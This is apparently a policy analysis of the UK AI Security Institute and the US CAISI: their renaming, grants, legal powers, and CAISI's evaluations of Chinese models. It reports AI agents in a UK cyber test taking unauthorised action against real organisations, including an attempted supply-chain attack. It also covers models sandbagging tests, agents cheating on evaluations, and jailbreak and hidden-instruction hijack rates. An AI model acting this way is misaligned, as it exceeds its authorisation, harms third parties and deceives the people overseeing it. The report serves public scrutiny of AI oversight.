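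By late September the UK AI Security Institute had to report a serious failure in its own testing. During a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute published an incident report, described changes to its security and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people rely on. The incident doesn't make the playbook's advice wrong, but anyone who copies the institute's set-up should also adopt the later security changes. The institute said on 1 October that some of that work was unfinished.

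### Grants

The institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control and in line with human intentions. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if the first 60 received all the money, but some may be for later rounds. The total includes partners' money, so the British government spent less than £27 million.

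An earlier programme funded research on protecting society from AI risks. It offered up to £200,000 per project and announced 20 awards in April 2025, so the awards came to at most £4 million unless the institute raised the limit.

The results of this funding are much harder to find. Beaumont wrote that the institute's funding programmes had attracted "thousands of proposals", which shows that researchers wanted the money. The institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes the calls for applications and the awards, but no review of what the grant holders found. The Alignment Project's researchers had been funded for only eight months by then, too short for most academic work to produce results. The 20 earlier projects had been running for a year and a half, long enough for at least some to have results.

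## What changed when the UK institute replaced "safety" with "security"?

When the institute changed its name, it dropped bias from its remit and added a team working on crime. Its research on weapons, hacking, persuasion and loss of human control continued, so the change was smaller than many critics expected. In November 2024 the government was also planning to establish the institute in law, but ministers stopped talking about the plan after the renaming, a change that attracted less notice.

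### What the minister announced

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In his speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented AI as a way out of slow growth, but said Britain would gain nothing unless it could mitigate the risks. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy.

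Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but gave no evidence for this.

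Kyle described three practical changes:

- a criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office
- an instruction to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed
- work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research arm), the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre

The defence partnership may not have been new. Kyle's letter says, in the present tense, that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the defence laboratory to assess what AI can do in areas of science with both civilian and military uses. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), his written statement of the same day, describes the partnership in the future tense. Links with the security services went back further, since the director of GCHQ sat on the Taskforce's advisory board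 in 2023.

Kyle was also inconsistent about how much would change. Computer Weekly quoted him saying that the institute's work "won't change" but that its "renewed focus" would protect citizens. In his statement, he called the security risks "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is fair for weapons and hacking, which the institute had tested from the start, but its original remit was wider. eWeek reported that the institute set out in November 2023 to study every kind of risk, from bias and false information to a loss of human control, and DSIT's founding paper also covered bias.

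Kyle kept the most speculative part of the old remit. Citing the international report that Bengio chairs, he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. His idea of "security" was therefore much broader than DSIT's in 2023, and closer to what DSIT then called "AI safety", except that it left out bias.

### The critics and the government's reply

Some of the press saw a retreat from ethics. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked the new name to the government's refusal to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris summit that same week. It reported that the institute would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. It was wrong about the risks of AI, since Kyle's examples included weapons of mass destruction, but the items on bias and free speech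 came from the government's own announcement.

Heidy Khlaaf was more worried about defence. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies AI's effects on society. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in the armed forces and security services. She argued that such models have security holes of their own, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear the systems for use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

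Replying for the government to the complaint about bias, Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of tackling discrimination by AI systems, and to his department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither programme, as he described them, involves testing unreleased frontier models. The institute had the best access to such models of any part of the government, so his reply left it unclear who, if anyone, would check them for bias before release.

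### What the institute did next

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Tested | Continued |
| Hacking | Tested | Continued, with longer and harder tests |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous agents | Expanded to self-replication, models hiding their abilities, and alignment |
| Persuasion and effects on society | Tested | Continued; large study of political persuasion published |
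| Fraud and other crime | Part of the 2023 remit | Separate team with the Home Office |
| Bias | Part of the 2023 remit; absent from the 2024 review | Excluded |

The institute's work on human influence is the best evidence that it did not abandon social questions. Its persuasion study appeared in 2025, but such a large project may well have started before the renaming. The research partnership with Google DeepMind that Beaumont described in December 2025 is stronger evidence than the study, because it was a plan for future work. It covered two subjects that do not fit easily under weapons or crime: "socio-affective alignment", which concerns how AI systems affect people's emotions and relationships, and AI's effect on economic activity.

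Research on controlling AI grew. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the first grant fund under the new name, which covered human oversight and control alongside misuse and the protection of critical industries. The much larger Alignment Project followed. When the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026, their main subject was the risk of losing control of AI, which most readers would probably associate with the institute's old name. The directors found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times.

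The critics were right about bias, but the institute may have moved away from it before Kyle did. Three months before the announcement, Ilott and Leung reviewed the institute's first year without mentioning bias or discrimination. They did write about AI that might "persuade and manipulate populations", which the institute went on studying. The renaming may therefore have made official a choice the institute had already made, or at least the low priority it already gave to bias.

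The new work on crime has fewer visible results. Beaumont did not list the criminal misuse team, fraud or child sexual abuse among his ten achievements, although the team was the main practical change announced in February. The team did exist, and DSIT covered it in its annual report. The omission may be because police work needs secrecy, or because ten months was too short to produce results worth announcing.

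Khlaaf's prediction about defence is hard to test for a similar reason. Beaumont mentioned exercises and briefings with "national security partners" but nothing about approving AI for military use. Kyle had described the defence laboratory's role as assessing what models can do in sensitive areas of science. That helps in judging a threat, but it doesn't amount to buying AI for the army. The institute could hardly publish much about secret work, though, so the lack of any public mention is weak evidence against the prediction.

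Her warning about industry is better supported. Beaumont listed closer collaboration with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere as an achievement, and said the work with the last three was part of wider agreements between those companies and the government. The government had a conflict of interest because it hoped the companies would help the economy grow while it employed the people who tested their products. Nobody has shown that this made a test result more favourable, and the institute has published unflattering findings about its partners' models.

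### The two yearly reviews side by side

Beaumont wrote that the institute had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". His review is easiest to judge when compared with the previous one.

| | *Our First Year* (November 2024) | *Our 2025 year in review* (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety | Turn science into practical action so that the UK stays safe and benefits from AI |
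| Order of topics | Testing, global governance, research by others | Trends Report, testing, evaluation methods, vulnerabilities, tools, grants, preparing government, international work, developers, the institute itself |
| Main figures | 16 models tested, 16 companies' safety commitments | Over 30 models tested, 76,000 study participants, 62,000 "vulnerabilities" |
| International aim | Agree red lines and how to respond to them | Work together on measuring advanced AI |
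| Stated limits | No model endorsed as safe, some results secret, evaluation a new science | None |
| Statutory footing | A "critical step" | Not mentioned |

The remit does not look much more focused. Beaumont's ten items range from emotional relationships with AI to rehearsals for a national crisis, and the only subject the government had clearly ruled out was one Ilott and Leung had already omitted. It is fairer to call the remit "clearer", since companies and applicants now knew that the institute did not decide what counted as bias.

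The stated purpose changed more. Ilott and Leung said their mission was to "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". Beaumont gave no formal mission, but wrote that everything pointed towards practical action "so the UK can stay safe while realising AI's enormous potential". The focus had moved from governments in general to the UK, and the institute's purpose now included the economic benefits of AI. Kyle made a similar argument in Munich.

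Beaumont reported more results than his predecessors, including flaws that companies had fixed, but gave fewer warnings about how to interpret them. Ilott and Leung wrote that no single test could settle whether a model was dangerous. Beaumont described the institute's evaluations as "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk" and wrote that it had put "hard numbers" behind what AI can do. Outsiders can't reproduce most of those evaluations, and some of the numbers were out of date within months.

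He also did not compare the year's work with the goals in the earlier review, although the comparison would have been fairly favourable to the institute. Ilott and Leung had wanted to test for more threats and work with more companies. By the end of 2025 the institute had built a benchmark for self-replication and was experimenting with ways to detect "sandbagging", when a model hides its abilities during a test. Beaumont also named Cohere as a collaborator, which Ilott and Leung had not done.

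The largest loss is in the international aims. Ilott and Leung set out a sequence in which governments would agree on what is known about AI's risks, define "tomorrow's red lines", track how close models were getting to them, and decide in advance how to respond. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 28 international partners had agreed that, without suitable precautions, frontier models should not be able to do certain things, such as help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. The institute was helping to turn this agreement into specific thresholds.

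International work came eighth in Beaumont's list, and under it he wrote only about measuring and understanding advanced AI. Suppose two institutes find that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If their governments had set a red line, they would already have agreed that the model needs extra precautions, but if they shared only measurements, they would agree on the score and still have to negotiate a response. Beaumont did not explain what had happened to the thresholds. Governments may have found them too hard to agree on, or handed the subject to diplomats. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" of November 2026 is closer to the aims of the 2024 review than to those of the 2025 one.

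The tone changed too. Ilott and Leung opened with the Bletchley summit's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and asked outright whether the most powerful models were dangerous. Beaumont, who had joined only a few months earlier, opened more cheerfully, with praise for his colleagues. But the letter to Burnham less than a year later was gloomier than either review.

### What happened to the promised law

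In November 2024 Ilott and Leung reported that the government had set out plans to give the institute a statutory footing. An act of parliament would set out its existence and powers, so that a minister couldn't abolish or redirect it by decision alone. Ilott and Leung expected this to clarify how developers should work with the institute and to help provide "the power and independence required" to make AI safer. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict regulation of AI, has written that the government repeated the promise in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a wider government AI bill, then in draft, that would address the risks of frontier AI to public safety.

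Kyle mentioned neither the statutory footing nor the bill when he explained the new name to Parliament in February 2025. In July an MP asked whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. The junior minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", so a medical regulator, for instance, deals with AI in medical devices. Her reply did not mention the institute.

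A similar question followed in the House of Lords, about binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered in October that the institute was committed to research on serious risks, and repeated the line about the point of use. Neither minister said that the government had dropped its plan to legislate, but neither took the opportunity to confirm it. Beaumont's silence in December was consistent with their answers, and as a civil servant he could hardly have lobbied for a law that ministers no longer promised.

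By 2026 MPs were more impatient. On 20 May, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's testing had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. A Liberal Democrat asked where the AI bill was. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited existing rules and new powers over chatbots that produce illegal content, but did not say when a bill would come.

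Ministers sounded more willing to legislate that autumn. On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect child workers in the Industrial Revolution achieved little until the state created factory inspectors in 1833. The institute, by contrast, has over a hundred technical experts but no law for them to enforce.

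On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026) interpreted it much more broadly in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She wrote that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run tests and punish those that refused. The law could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

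The government would hold those powers and could presumably ask the institute to do the testing. But the powers would apply only when a model is used in essential services, so they would fall short of the general right of access that campaigners want. The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

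### Should the institute have the power to compel access?

The main argument for compulsion is that voluntary access can fail when it matters most. A company worried about its new model may be the least willing to share it, and the White House showed in September 2026 that a foreign government can also interrupt access. The committee added that voluntary cooperation doesn't ensure that companies will report incidents or act when the institute's assessment is worse than their own. Even companies that cooperate choose what the public learns. When Burnham presented his principles to MPs, Byrne, who chairs the committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

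The need to test models before release strengthens the case for legal powers. The day before Reynolds spoke, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the head of MI6 had called for such testing because "released models cannot be recalled". This is especially true of open-weight models, since anyone can keep a copy. Legal powers might also make the institute more independent, because it could criticise a company without risking its access to that company's next model.

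Reynolds's main objection was that Britain depends on models from abroad. He argued that developers might withhold their products in response to a British law, and that Britain could achieve little alone because most frontier development happens in the United States and China. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that he preferred to leave oversight to each sector's regulators. Smith argued that delays would also harm security, because defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do.

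Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. These figures show that the danger is real but don't suggest that it is overwhelming. The EU has much stricter AI rules than Britain, yet its figure is only four percentage points higher, and even that gap may have other causes, such as privacy or competition law. A British testing requirement might cause more disruption than this if companies thought the market too small to justify the trouble, or less if the tests took only a week or two.

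Forcing companies to cooperate could also make the tests worse. Companies have given the institute versions of models without safeguards, details of their defences and weekly meetings with engineers. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but requiring it to be helpful would be harder. Lawyers might replace engineers in the meetings, and companies might share only what the law specified.

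The strength of these objections depends on what the law would do. Parliament could make the institute permanent, protect its budget and give it the right to publish its findings, all without forcing any developer to share a model. Such a law would give foreign companies no new reason to avoid Britain, so Reynolds's argument does not apply to that half of the 2024 promise. The government does not seem to have explained why it stopped pursuing that half.

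## What did the US institute achieve, and what became of it as CAISI?

The American institute changed its name less than four months after the British one did. It kept its voluntary tests of American models and began publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models. A bigger change followed in 2026, when President Trump gave security agencies the main decisions about testing new models and the institute stopped publishing its results.

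### The first-year record

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then filled the other senior posts, and NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had founded the research group that ARC Evals grew out of, so both governments were drawing on the same small group of testers.

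The institute does not seem to have published a first-year review like Ilott and Leung's. The closest substitute is a series of government announcements, which cover four main pieces of work.

In May 2024, as the Seoul summit began, Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support coordination between institutions. She also announced a plan for a global network of institutes, which would meet near San Francisco, where the US institute had just opened an office (NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

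That summer NIST published the institute's first draft guidance for developers, which covered how to measure and reduce the risk that people would misuse a powerful model, for example to make weapons or attack computers.

In August the institute signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after release, and do joint research with it on evaluation. The agreements were firmer than anything in the Bletchley text, though also voluntary. Within about three months, the institute had used this access to test an unreleased model from each company, together with the UK institute.

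In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired a taskforce on testing AI for national security. Its members came from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce gave the institute access to experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whom a standards agency would not normally employ.

Most of this was preparation. The vision was a plan, the guidance was still a draft, and the taskforce had only just started when the administration changed. The two joint tests were the main finished work that outsiders could read. In the same period, the British institute reported evaluating 16 models, although it published few details about most of them.

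### Ten million dollars a year

Funding explains some of the difference. The EA Crux Project gives the institute's initial budget as $10 million. Roll Call reported that Congress again provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In November 2026, ABC News gave the same yearly figure, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress had barely changed the funding in over two years, while the executive branch had added several tasks. A reliable staff count is harder to find, and ABC News described the body only as "tiny".

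Some of its supporters in Congress thought this was far too little. The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would exceed the British budget. He also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the funding later. Even if the bill had authorised $100 million, Congress would have needed another vote to provide the money.

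The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argued in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that no federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth for all the AI work the Commerce Department was supposed to do, and that the department should sponsor a new laboratory. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. A company that expects to be tested might well prefer one competent federal tester to many weaker ones.

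### From safety institute to standards centre

No statute established the institute; NIST had launched it at President Biden's direction. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. This removed much of the institute's political basis but did not abolish it. Kelly left in February. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, likely including many of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. It is unclear how many the institute lost.

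The institute also took no part in the Paris AI summit that month. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that the administration was about to choose a new name. Under an early draft of the press release, the body would keep largely the same responsibilities, including international work. Five days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name that omitted "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

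In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of the institute, which could not regulate anyone and whose main guidance was a voluntary draft. The six tasks in the same statement are a better guide to what changed.

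| Task | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, and open to private evaluators too | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Joint tests and the taskforce | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Guidance | Draft on misuse | Guidelines on security, and voluntary industry standards | Kept, with a stronger focus on security |
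| Work with other agencies | Taskforce | Defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence | Kept |
| International work | Building a network of institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and seeking American dominance of standards | New aim |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Measuring their abilities and use, and looking for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
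| Authenticating AI-generated content | In the 2023 announcement | Absent | Dropped |
| Risks to individual rights | In the 2024 vision | Absent | Dropped |

The word "demonstrable" could matter as much as any of the additions. Testers can show that a model writes working attack code, but they would struggle to show in advance that a future model might escape human control, so a cautious official could treat loss of control as outside the centre's job. The British government kept loss of control in its institute's remit when it changed the name.

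### A new label or a new purpose?

Some early readers of the statement saw little change. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, wrote that the name signalled a shift from safety towards rapid development, but that the main role seemed much the same. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had reason to welcome the institute's survival.

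Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by the Harvard Kennedy School, disagreed. He argued that the change marked a move from a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risks and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competition first.

FedScoop looked at the tasks in the announcement, most of which had survived, while Carvao focused more on the stated reasons for them, which had changed a great deal. The centre's later work is better evidence than either the tasks or the reasons, since officials can interpret the same list of tasks in many ways.

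The institute's public work changed along with its name. It had published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but CAISI's main published evaluations were of Chinese models, with American ones as the standard of comparison. This followed government policy, since Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had instructed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI still tested American products, and found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed in 2025, but it mostly gave American companies its findings privately.

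### The evaluations of Chinese models

| Models | Published | Scope | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 capability benchmarks, plus censorship | Best Chinese model so far, but behind American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | About eight months behind |
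| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus safeguards and security | Level with an American model released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | July 2026 | Hacking only | Well below the best American models |

CAISI's first evaluation, which was also its most political, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, using public benchmarks and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely to obey hidden instructions from an attacker (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI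 Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

The results support the conclusion that the DeepSeek models tested were easy to misuse or hijack, which is narrower than Lutnick's conclusion that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In 2024 the US institute had found that most of the public jailbreaks it tried worked against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that DeepSeek's models may have been weak partly because their safeguards lagged behind, rather than because they were foreign.

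CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This matters to anyone who uses the models to learn about China. However, the test covered only that party's talking points, not anyone else's, so it is a poor measure of overall political bias.

The finding on price became outdated fastest. In September 2025, one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

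NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* was calmer in tone, and in places it understated the model's results. It called Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Both models scored 40 per cent on one of the two hacking benchmarks, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5 per cent to DeepSeek's 36.7. Kimi also came first on one of the two mathematics tests, with 93.1 per cent to GPT-5's 91.8. On political questions it agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, a difference that an English-only test would have missed.

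### How CAISI measures a lag in months

A claim such as "eight months behind" has to combine many different tests. CAISI adapted a method that exam boards use to compare pupils and questions. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has an even chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should complete about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 would complete half the time. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then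 eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The difference came from the choice of tests. On three mathematics benchmarks V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can train a model on public test questions, even by accident, and a private test avoids this. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results. But V4 may have scored so high in mathematics simply because the tests were too easy to separate the models, not because it had been trained on the questions.

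The estimate could have moved by months if CAISI had used different tests for hacking and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and these two had only one benchmark each. V4 did badly on both, and CAISI estimated its hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), put that model level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. At least part of the drop in the measured lag, from eight months to six, could come from the different mix of tests, because CAISI did not include the abstract-reasoning benchmark on which V4 had scored so poorly.

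In other ways this 21-page report was the fairest of the series. CAISI used the developer's recommended mathematics prompt, which raised scores by 5 to 10 per cent, and repeated some of the developer's tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also published results that favoured the Chinese model. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

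CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers from the published files, so its results leave out any extra filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek applies to its online service. The American models in the safeguard tests had their companies' filters switched on. The comparison may be unfair for someone deciding which online service to trust, but it is reasonable for someone worried about criminals, who can download the same files and even remove the model's training to refuse.

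The joint test of Kimi K3 showed that a model can score well below the frontier on average and still have a capability that already matters. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its developer was about to release it for anyone to download (UK AISI and CAISI).

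The reports support Carvao's account of what CAISI published and FedScoop's account of how it worked. Competition with China determined which model evaluations CAISI made public. Its testing became more careful over time, and the later reports read like measurement work from a standards agency. CAISI also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, a problem that affects models from every country.

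### Three heads in four months

CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its methods. The government hired Collin Burns as director in April 2026 and removed him within days. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet), and by November the centre still had no permanent head.

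The centre published its last evaluation, of Kimi K3, two days after the news of Fall's departure. ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports. The timing could reflect a reluctance to publish anything controversial without a permanent director, or a White House wish for more secrecy while it prepared its own system for reviewing models.

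CAISI was renamed again after Trump told technology executives in late September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). Federal agencies adopted the term, though some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026)). CAISI became CAISSI, but this time only the name changed. The six tasks on its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

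Around the same time, the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared that political staff would alter or bury findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a body can gain influence inside government while the public learns less from it. The centre's official list of tasks did not have to change for any of this to happen, so the list is a poor guide to the centre's independence.

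### The 2026 order on testing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to show their most capable models to the government before release. He had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries that the order would harm American competitiveness. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing, although some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press.

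The published text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process for models that are unusually good at hacking. A company that has nearly finished such a model can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, decides with the help of classified tests. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

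Thirty days is generous compared with the one to two weeks that the UK institute's standard tests take. But the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify.

| Job under the order | Who leads | Role of the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified tests | Treasury, NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA | Consulted through NIST's director |
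| Decide which models are covered | NSA director | None specified |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through NIST's director |
| Coordinate the repair of software flaws | Treasury, consulting NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | None specified |

The order does not mention CAISI. For all four jobs, the agencies must consult the National Cyber Director, a White House official whose office asked companies in September to hold new models back from the UK institute. CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations of national security risks, so the decision to classify the main cyber tests moved them outside its normal work.

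CAISI may have more influence than the order's text suggests. Raman has run both NIST and the centre since July, so when the agencies consult NIST's director, they also consult the centre's acting head. The centre's staff had more public experience of comparing frontier models than anyone else in the federal government, and the NSA would waste that experience by ignoring them. The centre is presumably still responsible for biological and chemical tests, because the order gives them to nobody else.

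The framework might settle the matter, but the government has kept it private. The administration finished it by its 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed this two days later without giving details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, pointed out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. Like the UK institute, the agencies have good reason to keep the exact tests secret, but it is harder to see why the public should not know which agencies take part.

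A second criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, should check the assessments, and that NIST should publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra check would take time, though these centres already have secure buildings and government contracts. Under this proposal the NSA would keep the final decision and NIST would gain a clearer role, but CAISI would not get back the main cyber tests.

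The US government has used both mandatory restrictions and voluntary agreements. Less than two weeks after the order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it allowed only citizens to access two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In September, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The centre would be a natural choice to check whether companies kept such promises, but nobody had publicly given it that job.

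### Which first-year achievements survived

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have lasted in practice. In July 2026, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot get those versions, so both companies must still have been giving the centre special access.

| First-year achievement | State by late 2026 |
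|---|---|
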